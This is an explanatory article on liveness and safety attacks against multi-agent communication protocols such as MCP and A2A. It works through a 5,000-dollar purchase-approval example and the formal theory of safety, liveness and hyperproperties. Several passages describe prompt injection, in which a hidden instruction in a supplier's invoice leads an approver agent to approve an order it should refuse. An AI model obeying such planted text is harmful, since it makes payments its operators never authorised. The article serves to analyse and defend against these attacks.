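# Liveness attacks and safety attacks in multi-agent communication protocols

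## Agents, messages and attackers

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that divide a job and coordinate by sending each other messages. An attacker can disrupt the job by interfering with these messages. A liveness attack keeps a message or a decision from arriving, while a safety attack delivers a false or altered message or sends a secret one to the wrong place. Both terms come from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines cooperate over unreliable links.

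### Agents built on language models

A large language model produces text in response to text, and an agent is such a model with the means to act. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, give the example of a trip. A language model alone can write an itinerary, while an agent can check the weather, buy the train tickets and book the hotel. To do so, it may have to deal with agents that belong to the railway and the hotel company. In other systems, a single operator runs all the agents. MetaGPT and ChatDev, for example, are research systems that write software, using different agents for different stages of development.

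Agents usually know about each other's work only through the messages they exchange. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), a study of attacks on multi-agent systems, describes communication as the mechanism that turns the agents' separate outputs into one decision. A later agent may correct an earlier agent's mistake or an attacker's change to a message, but it may also accept either one and build on it.

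Agents communicate with users, with other agents, and with the environment, which is Kong and colleagues' term for tools and data stores. Two open standards now cover much of the traffic with tools and other agents.

### MCP and A2A in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts. The host is the application that coordinates the language model and enforces the user's permissions. Clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server, a program that offers a tool or a body of data, such as a file store. Clients send calls to servers. If a server requires more information, it returns a reply requesting it, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. Servers send even notices of changes on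 a stream that the client has opened.

The current version, dated 28 July 2026, made the protocol stateless. Each request carries everything the server needs to read it, so the server does not have to remember a session. The new version also dropped a recovery feature, so if a connection breaks during a reply, the request is now lost and the client has to send it again under a new number (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client cannot tell from the break alone whether the server had already done the work, which matters more for a payment than for a search.

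The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Since August 2026, A2A and MCP have both been hosted by the foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version and 1.1 as a release candidate.

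An A2A exchange is between a client that requests a task and a remote agent that performs it. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The client fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a small file, usually at a fixed web address, that lists the agent's name, skills, network addresses and login requirements.
2. The client logs in by one of the listed methods and sends a message, which may contain text, files or structured data.
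3. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a current state such as "submitted", "working" or "input required".
4. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and after that it accepts no further messages.
5. The output of the task, for example a document, comes back as an artifact.

The remote agent is opaque to the client. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plans, only its card, the task's identifier and the states the task passes through. A client can follow a task by keeping a connection open, by asking repeatedly, or by registering a web address to which the remote agent posts updates. With the last method, the client should expect some updates to arrive twice. A client can also request cancellation. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol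 Specification*, the remote agent attempts to cancel the task, but success is not guaranteed, since the task may already have finished.

Many agents use both protocols, taking on a job through A2A and reaching their own tools through MCP.

### A 5,000-dollar order

Suppose a company runs a buyer agent, a payment agent and an approver agent. A normal purchase takes four messages:

1. The buyer sends the payment agent an order for 5,000 dollars, with the supplier's account number.
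2. The payment agent asks the approver for approval.
3. The approver approves or refuses.
4. The payment agent answers the buyer: paid, refused or cancelled.

Under the company's rules, the payment agent may pay only after the approver has approved. The buyer can cancel at any time before payment. Every order should receive an answer within 60 seconds, and nobody outside the three agents should learn what an order contains.

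In A2A terms, the buyer is the client, the payment agent is the remote agent, the order opens a task and the receipt is an artifact. The payment agent also acts as a client when it consults the approver. A2A includes none of the company's rules. The agents can break a rule even when the protocol carries every message correctly, so judging whether an attack has succeeded requires knowing the rules.

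### What an attacker can do to a message

Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) propose *MIRROR*, a defence for messages between agents, and consider an attacker who can read, modify, drop, delay and replay messages in transit. Adding reordering, forgery and flooding gives eight actions, which differ considerably in what an attacker needs to carry them out.

| Action | What the attacker does | What it takes |
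|---|---|---|
| Read | Learns the content of a message | Access to a point where the message is unencrypted |
| Drop | Keeps a message from arriving at all | Control of a point that the message has to pass |
| Delay | Holds a message back and releases it later | Control of a point that the message has to pass |
| Reorder | Lets a later message overtake an earlier one | The ability to hold back the earlier one |
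| Replay | Sends a recorded message again | A copy, and a receiver that does not check for repeats |
| Alter | Changes a genuine message on its way | Control of a point on the path, and a receiver that cannot detect the change |
| Forge | Invents a message in another agent's name | A way to pass as that agent |
| Bury | Sends so much other traffic that the message waits too long or never gets its turn | Permission to send, or merely a receiver that listens to strangers |

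Burying a message requires the least of the attacker, who does not need to be positioned between the two agents. A receiver can defend itself by limiting how much it accepts from each sender. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) checks four agent protocols (MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP) for twelve weaknesses, one of which is the absence of such limits.

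Networks also lose, delay, reorder and duplicate messages when no attacker is present, so an agent that has waited 60 seconds for an approval often knows only that something went wrong. A forged approval with a valid-looking signature is much harder to explain as an accident.

### Outsiders and insiders

An attacker's abilities depend on its position in the system. The standard model of an outsider is the Dolev–Yao attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in the early 1980s. This attacker controls the whole network and can read, drop, delay, replay and invent messages, but it cannot break cryptography. It cannot read an encrypted order without the key, and it cannot forge an approval that passes the payment agent's check without the approver's signing key. Cryptography does not prevent the attacker from dropping messages, because it can discard a message without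 decrypting it.

The model assumes the worst about the network, but it also assumes that encryption protects a message all the way from one agent to the other, which may not be true in practice. Lun and colleagues note that agents often communicate through third-party gateways that routinely decrypt each message and encrypt it again. A hostile gateway can therefore read and change the plain text, even though it belongs to no agent. The attacker in *MIRROR* is weaker than a Dolev–Yao attacker in one respect, because it controls only some of the routes between two agents. Lun and colleagues also assume that the sender and the receiver are both honest, and state that their defence does not work if either is dishonest.

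A dishonest sender or receiver is an insider. Researchers in distributed computing call it a Byzantine agent, meaning a member of the group that may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine approver holds a genuine key, so its messages pass every check of origin. It can approve an order it should refuse, stay silent, or equivocate, which means telling different members different things in the same round, such as "refused" to the buyer and "approved" to the payment agent.

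Byzantine agents need not be malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides them into adversarial agents, which depart from the protocol, and faulty agents, which follow it but give wrong answers through error or limited ability. The reliable agents cannot tell the two apart. Language models also often fail to agree when there is no attacker. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a single number within 50 rounds. Of the 600 runs with no Byzantine member, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The models were small (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) and far behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentage will not apply to those, but the result is a reason not to read every missing decision as an attack.

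Researchers also differ in how much they allow a Byzantine agent to do. Berdoz and colleagues let the Byzantine agents they added to the groups propose any value with any justification, but not equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages. A system that withstands agents restricted in this way may still fail against one that can equivocate.

There is some dispute over whether the Byzantine model suits language models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical theory presumes deterministic and verifiable agents, whereas language models give varying outputs for reasons that nobody can inspect. The theory also fixes the number of Byzantine members in advance, while a real compromise can spread from agent to agent. These objections seem to weaken the classical guarantees more than the definition, since "may behave arbitrarily"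 covers an erratic language model. However, honest agents become harder to recognise, because two of them may answer the same question differently.

Language models also blur the distinction between outsiders and insiders. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a supplier's invoice, in the hope that the agent obeys them. If an outsider does this to the approver and it obeys, the approver becomes Byzantine even though the outsider never stole a key.

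### Three security goals and three attacks

Security specialists traditionally sort harm by three goals. Confidentiality means keeping information secret from those with no right to it. Integrity means keeping it correct and authentic, so that a message is what its supposed sender wrote. Availability means that people and programs can use information and services when they need them. Anbiaee and colleagues consider frameworks built on these goals no longer sufficient for AI agents, but they still grade the impact of each weakness largely by them. They rate mass data theft, execution of unauthorised tasks and system-wide disruption as high impact.

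The 5,000-dollar order can go wrong under each of the goals.

The approver approves the order, but an attacker drops the approval message. The payment agent keeps waiting, and the minute passes without the buyer getting an answer. No money has moved and every message that arrived was genuine, so the loss is one of availability.

The approver has refused the order, but an attacker suppresses the refusal and sends the payment agent a forged approval in the approver's name. The payment agent pays the 5,000 dollars, and the buyer receives the "paid" message well within the minute. The system has responded quickly, but its integrity has failed because it made a payment that the approver had refused.

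**An overheard message.** An attacker copies the order on its way to the payment agent and lets the original through unchanged. The approver approves the order, the payment agent pays, and the buyer gets its answer in ten seconds. The three agents can't distinguish this from an ordinary purchase, but the order is no longer confidential because an outsider now knows the supplier, the price and the account number.

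The blocked approval is a liveness attack, which succeeds when a required message, answer or decision arrives late or not at all. The forged approval and the overheard order are safety attacks, which succeed when the attacker forges, alters or exposes a message and so causes something forbidden. In these examples, the forbidden outcomes are an unapproved payment and a disclosure.

In this definition, "safety" has its technical meaning from distributed computing. A safety requirement is that some specified bad thing never happens, and a liveness requirement is that some specified good thing eventually happens. Neither term refers specifically to AI safety, the field concerned with harm from AI systems in general, or to safety in the everyday sense. A payment agent that never paid anyone would fully meet the safety requirement against unapproved payments, but it would be useless to the company.

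## Safety and liveness as properties of an execution

The company forbids payments without approval, and it requires an answer to every order. Computer scientists began to distinguish these two kinds of rule in the 1970s, while looking for ways to prove programs correct. By 1985 they had exact definitions of both.

### From Lamport to Alpern and Schneider

In 1967 Robert Floyd published a method for proving two things about a program that runs alone. Partial correctness means that the program never stops with a wrong result, and termination means that it does stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he began writing programs with several simultaneous processes in 1973. Few of them were supposed to stop, so he had to generalise both of Floyd's ideas.

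In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) used "safety" for the general form of partial correctness and "liveness" for the general form of termination. In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with limited room and a consumer takes them out. He proved two safety properties: the producer never adds a message to a full buffer, and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer.

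Lamport's original definitions of safety and liveness were informal. He gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave one of liveness the following year.

### The two definitions

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they make its execution infinite by repeating the last state forever. A property is the set of executions that meet some requirement, and a system has the property if all of its executions belong to that set.

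Let Inf be the set of all infinite sequences of states and Fin the set of all finite ones. For an execution σ, let σᵢ be its prefix of length i, meaning its first i states. Writing two sequences side by side means that the second continues the first. A property P is a safety property if and only if

∀σ ∈ Inf: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Inf: σᵢβ ∉ P

If an execution violates a safety property, it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. "No payment without prior approval" is such a property. If the payment agent pays an order that nobody has approved, the execution has violated the property at that point, and neither a later approval nor a refund changes this. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, identifies the step at fault as the last step of the shortest prefix that violates the property.

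P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α ∈ Fin: ∃β ∈ Inf: αβ ∈ P

A requirement is a liveness property if every finite prefix of an execution has some continuation that meets it. Leaving cancellations aside, "The payment agent eventually pays or refuses every order" is a liveness property because, however long an order has waited, the agent might still refuse it in the next state. An observer who sees no answer for a week therefore cannot conclude that the agents have broken the rule.

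The continuation β may be any sequence of states, including one the system could never produce, and it may depend on the prefix. Alpern and Schneider considered a stricter notion, absolute liveness, which requires that any execution with the property still has it when appended to any prefix. The company's rule does not meet this requirement. An execution with no orders satisfies the rule, but appending it to a prefix with an open order leaves that order unanswered. Alpern and Schneider regard rules of the form "every request leads to a response" as liveness, so they kept the looser definition. They also argue that no definition looser than this one would work, because a property with an irreparable prefix forbids that prefix and is therefore partly a safety property.

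The set of all executions, which excludes nothing, is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property. Requirements that depend on several executions together, such as some forms of secrecy or an average response time, meet neither definition.

### Every property is an intersection of the two

Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, "pay only after approval, and eventually pay or refuse" is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The whole rule is not a safety property, because an order that waits forever violates it even though the rule could still be satisfied at every moment. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can satisfy the rule. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

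Their proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness. Two executions are close if they agree for a long time. By this measure, safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. The argument also works with prefixes alone.

For any property P, let C(P) be the set of executions whose every finite prefix is a prefix of some execution in P. Let L = P ∪ (Inf − C(P)), the set of executions that are in P or outside C(P).

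1. C(P) contains P. If σ is in P, each of its prefixes is a prefix of an execution in P, namely σ itself.
2. C(P) is a safety property. If σ is outside C(P), it has a prefix α that begins no execution in P. Every continuation of α still has α as a prefix, so it is outside C(P) too. No continuation can repair α, as the definition of safety requires.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence α. If α begins some execution in P, that execution is a continuation of α inside L. If α begins no execution in P, every continuation of α is outside C(P) and therefore inside L. Either way, α has a continuation in L.
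4. The intersection of C(P) and L is P. An execution in L is either in P or outside C(P). Requiring it to be in C(P) as well leaves only the executions in P, and by step 1 it leaves all of them.

Now let P be the company's combined rule. If a prefix contains no unapproved payment, the payment agent can still satisfy P by refusing every open order. Once an unapproved payment has occurred, no continuation can satisfy P. C(P) is therefore exactly the property "no payment without prior approval".

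For L, the construction gives the stranger property "either the agents keep the whole rule, or somebody makes an unapproved payment". A company can instead write the more natural "eventually pay or refuse", because its intersection with C(P) is the same. Lamport (2000) points out in *Fairness and Hyperfairness* that this kind of substitution is always allowed, and that the construction's L is the weakest choice.

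The safety half is less flexible. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, proves that C(P) is the strongest safety property that P implies. Whether an execution has passed a point of no return therefore does not depend on how the company words a given rule. This matters because Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that there are at least two states, a and b. The first liveness property is P plus all executions that end by repeating a forever, and the second is P plus all those that end by repeating b forever. Only the executions in P belong to both. Even "no payment without prior approval" can be written as two liveness properties in this way, but its C(P) remains the same.

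For a single order, "approved" means that the approver has approved it, and "paid" and "refused" are the payment agent's final answers. Three executions show how safety can hold without liveness, and liveness without safety.

| Execution | No payment without prior approval | Eventually paid or refused |
|---|---|---|
| waiting, approved, paid, paid, … | Holds | Holds |
| waiting, approved, approved, approved, … | Holds | Fails, but at no particular state |
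| waiting, paid, paid, paid, … | Fails at the second state | Holds |

The second row shows the blocked approval and the third shows the forged one. An execution with two orders can break both rules, for example if the payment agent pays one order without approval and never answers the other.

### Attacks as added behaviour

*Revisiting Liveness Properties in the Context of Secure Systems* (Gärtner, 2002) treats an attack like a fault, as behaviour added to the system. The analyst starts with the steps that the agents can take and adds the steps that the attacker can take, such as deleting an approval in transit or forging one. The enlarged system has its old executions and some new ones. It withstands the attack only if all of them satisfy the rule, so the attacker needs only one execution that violates it, however improbable.

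This gives a formal version of both attacks. Let R be the set of executions that are possible under attack, and P the rule.

- A safety attack succeeds if it produces an execution in R that is outside C(P). At some step, the execution has passed the point where any continuation could satisfy P.
- A liveness attack succeeds if it produces an execution in R that is inside C(P) but outside P. Every prefix could still have continued in a way that satisfied P, but the required answer or decision never comes.

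An attack on a safety property succeeds at a definite moment, and the attacker can then stop. If the forged approval makes the payment agent pay at 10:03, the attack has succeeded at 10:03. Even if the company later recovers the money, that reduces the damage but does not undo the breach.

No finite point in an execution settles that a liveness property has been violated, so the attacker has to prevent an answer for the whole of the remaining execution. The attacker can keep interfering forever, or interfere once and leave the system in a state from which its own steps never lead to an answer. The second method is possible because the definition of liveness counts continuations that the system cannot produce. For example, an order may be "repairable" in the formal sense even though no agent will ever process it again.

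Lamport's notion of machine closure covers this gap. A safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed if every finite sequence that satisfies S has a continuation that satisfies both. If S describes the steps that the system can take, machine closure means that the system can never, in Lamport's phrase, "paint itself into a corner". An attacker may still be able to force it into a state from which it cannot satisfy L. For example, if an MCP client never resends a request lost to a broken connection, an attacker can leave an order unanswered for good by cutting one connection. If the client keeps trying, the attacker has to cut the connection on every attempt.

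The two kinds of attack also call for different checks. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows that a proof of safety needs only an invariance argument, which establishes that a statement holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For the order, the analyst would check that no step the attacker takes can make "if paid, then approved" false. A proof of liveness generally also needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of steps left before the answer. An attacker can defeat that proof by stopping the quantity from falling, without making any false statement.

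Gärtner sorts faults by the property they directly endanger. A crashed process endangers liveness, while cosmic rays that corrupt a spacecraft's memory can endanger safety. Byzantine behaviour can endanger both. A Dolev–Yao attacker can discard every message forever, so under such an attack no system that depends on the network can guarantee an answer. Researchers therefore weaken the requirement to something like "if the network delivers all messages, every honest agent eventually decides".

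### A deadline is a safety property

The company actually wants its answers within 60 seconds. Formally, this is a safety property, although it looks like a stricter liveness requirement. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport explains that "This happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property because the first billion years are a finite part of the execution, and anyone who examined them would know whether it had happened.

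The change comes from making time part of the state. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport adds a variable called *now*, which holds the current time, and a process that only increases it. If the state also records when the buyer placed each order, the deadline forbids any state in which an order is still open and *now* is more than 60 seconds past the order's recorded time. Once the system has entered such a state, a later answer cannot undo the violation.

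The deadline alone does not guarantee an answer. Suppose the clock in the model reads 30 seconds after the order, then 40, 45, 48 and so on, getting closer to one minute but never reaching it. The agents never miss the deadline because it never passes, and the order can stay open forever. Lamport calls such executions Zeno behaviours. Real time does not behave like this, so the analyst can add the requirement that *now* eventually exceeds every number. This requirement is itself a liveness property, but the analyst assumes it of the clock instead of having to prove liveness separately for the agents.

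Deadlines complicate the naming of attacks. An attacker who holds an approval back for two minutes, past its deadline, breaks a safety property without forging, altering or exposing anything. If attacks were named after the formal class of the rule they break, this attack's name would change whenever the company added a time limit. It is more useful to name attacks by what the rule requires. A liveness attack is therefore one that defeats a requirement for something to arrive, with or without a deadline, and the formal definition above covers the case without one. The step at fault also differs, since the shortest bad prefix ends with a clock tick when a deadline passes and with an agent's action when a payment is made without approval.

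### Freedom from deadlock

Alpern and Schneider also list freedom from deadlock as a safety property. A deadlock is a state in which no process can take a step. Freedom from deadlock might seem to be a liveness property, since a deadlocked system never finishes anything.

A deliberately bad algorithm in Lamport's book shows how a deadlock arises. At the company, it would apply to two payment agents that share an account and must not pay at the same time. Before paying, each agent raises a flag, then waits until the other's flag is down. If both raise their flags before either checks the other's, both wait forever. They never pay at the same time, so that safety rule holds, but neither can pay.

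Deadlock counts as a bad thing because it happens at an identifiable state, and no later event can change the fact that the system reached it. The missing payments are a separate matter. "The agents never reach a state in which nobody can act" is a safety property, while "every order eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. A deadlock violates the safety property immediately, but violates the liveness property only over the whole execution.

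Researchers use the term "deadlock freedom" inconsistently. In work on mutual exclusion, the problem of keeping two processes from using something at once, it usually means that if some process is waiting for its turn, some process eventually gets one, which is a liveness property. Lamport calls this a misuse of the term, although he adopts it himself when he discusses mutual exclusion. The condition also rules out livelock, in which processes keep taking steps but make no progress. For example, an approver might ask for the supplier's tax number, receive it, and ask again, without end. No single exchange violates the condition, since any of them could have been the last. Language models can nearly always produce another message, so livelock seems a more likely failure among agents than deadlock.

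The condition is also weaker than it sounds, because it holds as long as *some* process gets its turn. An attacker who blocks one buyer's orders and lets everyone else's through breaks the company's rule, which covers *every* order, but does not break this condition.

Provoking a deadlock, like causing a missed deadline, counts as a liveness attack if the attacker's aim is to keep an answer from arriving. The safety formulation is still useful to a defender, because a monitor that can see the state of all the agents can detect a deadlock from that state alone and a missed deadline as soon as the deadline passes. It cannot detect a livelock with certainty by observation alone, however long it runs.

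### An attack that ends after an hour

Lamport described his own concept of liveness as "always an approximation to the property we really care about." He explained that people want a program to finish within 100 years, but proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing. They instead prove that it eventually finishes, which at least excludes an endless loop.

Suppose that an attacker blocks every approval from 12:00 to 13:00. The agents keep resending their messages, and by 13:05 every order has its answer. Under the rule "eventually pay or refuse", the attack has failed, and it would still have failed if it had lasted a year before the orders were answered. Under the 60-second rule, the company has missed the deadline for every order placed during the attack before 12:59. If an order came in at noon, the first breach occurred just after 12:01. Nearly all real attacks end,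 so an unbounded liveness property is too lenient to judge them. A company that wants to know whether an outage harmed it has to specify a maximum delay.

The unbounded version does distinguish an outage that ends with the attack from one that outlasts it. If the agents had not resent their messages, or if the blocked approvals had caused a deadlock, some orders would still have been open at 13:05 and would never have closed. The hour of interference would also have broken the liveness property.

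A liveness violation is also stronger evidence against a protocol than a missed deadline. An attacker who can block an answer forever can make the protocol miss any deadline, whether a minute or a century. But a proof that every order eventually gets an answer does not guarantee that the answer will meet any particular deadline. Lamport defends liveness as a compromise on similar grounds, arguing that an algorithm that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years.

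Gärtner adds a problem specific to security. If a protocol only has to finish eventually, an attacker who controls the network can delay the end for as long as it takes to break the encryption. Trying every key of k bits takes up to 2ᵏ attempts, which is impractical for a long key but still finite, and liveness allows any finite delay. He recommends adding an efficiency property from work by Christian Cachin, Klaus Kursawe and Victor Shoup. It requires that, whatever the attacker does, the total length of the messages honest agents send stays below a fixed polynomial in k, except with negligible probability. This prevents the attacker from prolonging the protocol long enough to try every key.

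## How safety and liveness relate to confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality, integrity and availability each include requirements of several formal kinds, and many confidentiality requirements are not properties of a single execution. A common rule of thumb equates availability with liveness, and confidentiality and integrity with safety. It fits the blocked approval, the forged approval and the overheard order, but it does not hold in general for any of the three goals.

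### Why one execution cannot reveal a leak

The standard formal account of confidentiality is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It separates users who may know a secret from users who may not. As Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, the actions of the privileged users must not change what the others observe. A close variant requires that replacing one secret with another not change what an outsider sees.

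Suppose that the three agents encrypt every message and pad it to a standard length, so that an outsider on the network can see only the timing of messages. The approver takes 20 seconds to reply to a 5,000-dollar order and 2 seconds to reply to a 50-dollar one, so the outsider sees a longer gap in an execution with the larger order. An outsider who knows the approver's habits can infer the size of the order from the gap.

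Neither execution reveals the leak by itself. The 20-second execution could also occur at a company whose approver takes 20 seconds over every order, and the 2-second execution could occur at one whose approver always takes 2 seconds. Both of these companies keep the amount secret, so a rule that checked executions one at a time would have to permit all of their executions. It would then also permit a company that has only these two executions, and that company leaks the amount. Therefore, no set of permitted executions can express noninterference.

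Whether a system leaks also depends on what an outsider can observe. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero and outputs nothing. It is secure against someone who sees only its outputs, but not against someone who can also measure how long it runs.

### Hyperproperties

To cover such requirements, Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define policies on whole systems rather than on single executions. They treat a system as the set T of all its executions. A hyperproperty H is the set of systems that a policy allows, and T satisfies H if T is a member of H. Every ordinary property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

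Clarkson and Schneider then generalised safety and liveness. They imagine an observer who can restart the system at any time, and who has therefore seen a finite set M of unfinished executions. Write M ≤ T if every member of M is the beginning of some execution in T. H is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, if and only if

∀T: T ∉ H ⇒ ∃M: M ≤ T and ∀T′: M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ H

H is a liveness hyperproperty, or hyperliveness, if and only if

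∀M: ∃T: M ≤ T and T ∈ H

A violation of hypersafety can therefore always be shown with finite evidence, and no further behaviour can undo it. For hyperliveness, any finite evidence is compatible with some system that meets the requirement. The decomposition theorem also holds for hyperproperties, so every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property.

Confidentiality has examples of both. Observational determinism requires that two executions that look alike to the outsider at the start continue to look alike. It is hypersafety, because the 20-second and 2-second executions together violate it, and nothing the company does later can change that. An analyst can check it with ordinary safety methods by simulating two copies of the system side by side, one with each amount, and proving that the outsider's two views never differ. Some secrets need more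 copies. For example, if a system splits a key into k shares, it may take k executions, each outputting one share, to show that the system has given away the whole key.

Observational determinism is very strict for agents built on language models, because their response times vary anyway. Generalised noninterference allows variation, but it requires that for any two executions there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything the outsider sees in the other. At the company, every gap that occurs with one amount must be possible with every other amount. This is a hyperliveness property, so no finite number of test runs can prove a violation. A tester who has seen 5,000 dollars with a 20-second gap and 50 dollars with a 2-second gap cannot rule out that the opposite pairings also occur.

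The permissive version has two weaknesses. It covers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so the company would pass even if 5,000-dollar orders took 20 seconds in 99 cases out of 100 and 50-dollar orders almost never did. A system that meets the requirement can also stop meeting it by becoming more predictable. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among them. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could do, but it leaks the bit. By contrast, removing executions can never break an ordinary property or a hypersafety requirement.

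Whether a limit on partial leaks is hypersafety or hyperliveness depends on how the leak is measured. Clarkson and colleagues consider a limit of n bits measured by min-entropy, which reflects the outsider's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, 2ⁿ + 1 executions with the same public inputs but different public outputs violate the limit, so it is hypersafety. For a limit of one bit, three executions with distinguishable gaps are enough to show a violation. But *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) proves that an upper limit measured by Shannon entropy is hyperliveness. This measure is an average, so further executions that reveal little can presumably lower it.

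"Safety" has a second use in this field, which can make the classifications look contradictory. Researchers often write hyperproperties as formulas that begin with quantifiers over executions ("for any two executions there is a third"), followed by a condition those executions must meet. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) calls a formula "temporal safety" if that condition is a safety property. Generalised noninterference qualifies because its third execution must match the other two at every moment, but *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) points out that it is also hyperliveness.

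### Leaks through silence

An agent can also leak a secret by not answering. If the approver hangs whenever an order names a certain supplier, an outsider who sees no reply has a clue to the supplier's identity. The outsider can never be certain, since the reply might still come, which is why such leaks do not fit hypersafety. Clarkson and Schneider found that a version of noninterference that forbids these leaks is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

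In *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, Cecchetti (2025) splits the strong form of noninterference into two parts and shows that it is exactly their intersection. The first part is hypersafety, and it forbids leaks through the content of visible events but tolerates leaks through silence. The second, leakage-free progress, is hyperliveness, and it requires that the events an outsider has seen so far determine whether another will follow. Cecchetti checked the intersection theorem by computer, but not the classification of the parts as hypersafety and hyperliveness.

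This matters when an attacker can influence an agent. Cecchetti gives the example of a phone app whose map-drawing code comes from an untrusted source. The code is allowed to see the user's exact location, but the server is allowed to learn only the region. Malicious code could reveal certain locations by hanging on purpose when the user is there, so stopping a message can expose a secret even if nothing forbidden is sent.

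### Maximum and mean response time

Availability is the goal that fits the rule of thumb best, since "every order eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Adding a 60-second deadline turns it into a safety property. Service contracts often limit an average instead, and Clarkson and Schneider write a limit of one second on the mean response time as

RT = {T | mean(⋃ₜ∈ₜₕₑ ₛₑₜ T respTimes(t)) ≤ 1}

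Here respTimes(t) stands for the response times in execution t, and ⋃ pools them over all executions in T. A system is in RT if the mean of the pooled times, counting repeated times separately, is at most one second.

Suppose the company promises a mean response time of at most 30 seconds. In ten test orders, nine answers take 10 seconds and one takes 600, so the mean is 69 seconds. Another twenty orders answered in 10 seconds each lower it to just under 30. Because enough quick answers can bring the mean of any finite record below 30 seconds, a limit on the mean over all executions is a hyperliveness property. If the company had instead promised a maximum of 60 seconds, the 600-second answer would have broken that promise permanently.

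Whether a system promises a maximum or a mean response time determines which attacks count as violations. An attacker who delays one order in a thousand by ten minutes breaks the maximum but adds only about 0.6 seconds to the mean. If the attacker instead slows every answer from 10 seconds to 50, the system breaks its promised mean but stays within the maximum.

### Integrity

Clarkson and Schneider state that integrity includes examples of safety, hypersafety and hyperliveness, but they name none. In the purchase order, the integrity requirement "no payment without prior approval" is a safety property.

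Reversing noninterference gives a hypersafety requirement that untrusted inputs not influence trusted results. Cecchetti's definitions cover this case as well as secrecy. Suppose the approver reads the supplier's invoice. In one execution, the invoice ends with a polite greeting and the approver refuses the order. In another, identical except that the invoice ends with a hidden instruction, the approver approves it. Either decision might be reasonable by itself, but the pair violates the requirement that the invoice's closing text make no difference. If the approver's decisions can vary even when the invoice is the same, a tester would have to compare how often it approves with each text, because a single pair could differ by chance.

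Integrity can also require that something good happen. "Every receipt with a wrong amount is eventually corrected" is a liveness property. "At least 99% of receipts, over all executions, state the right amount" is hyperliveness, for the same reason that the mean response time requirement is.

### Two classifications that seem independent

From examples like these, Clarkson and Schneider conclude that the three security goals "would seem to be orthogonal to hypersafety and hyperliveness". An analyst therefore cannot tell a requirement's formal class from the goal it serves. Yu and Gligor, early researchers on denial of service, likewise held that it can violate either safety or liveness properties.

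Clarkson and Schneider still call the relation between the two schemes an open question. They knew of no formal definition that covered confidentiality, integrity and availability together, and these goals overlap. If a user cannot read a value, for example, one analyst might call that confidentiality and another unavailability. Their examples show that the rule of thumb has exceptions, but it may still hold as a tendency, and the most familiar requirements do follow it.

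Requirements that mix these goals are even harder to divide into safety and liveness. Robust declassification lets a system release some secrets but does not let an attacker influence which ones or when, so it concerns both confidentiality and integrity. Testing it requires four executions, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. Cecchetti found that separating content from silence does not divide this requirement into hypersafety and hyperliveness, and left finding the right division to future work.

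### Pavlovic and Seidel's authority and availability

Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) link the schemes more closely in *Security Science (SecSci)*. Their two requirements for access to resources are authority, meaning that the system rejects bad requests, and availability, meaning that it grants good ones. They define these as local versions of safety and liveness that account for what each user can see.

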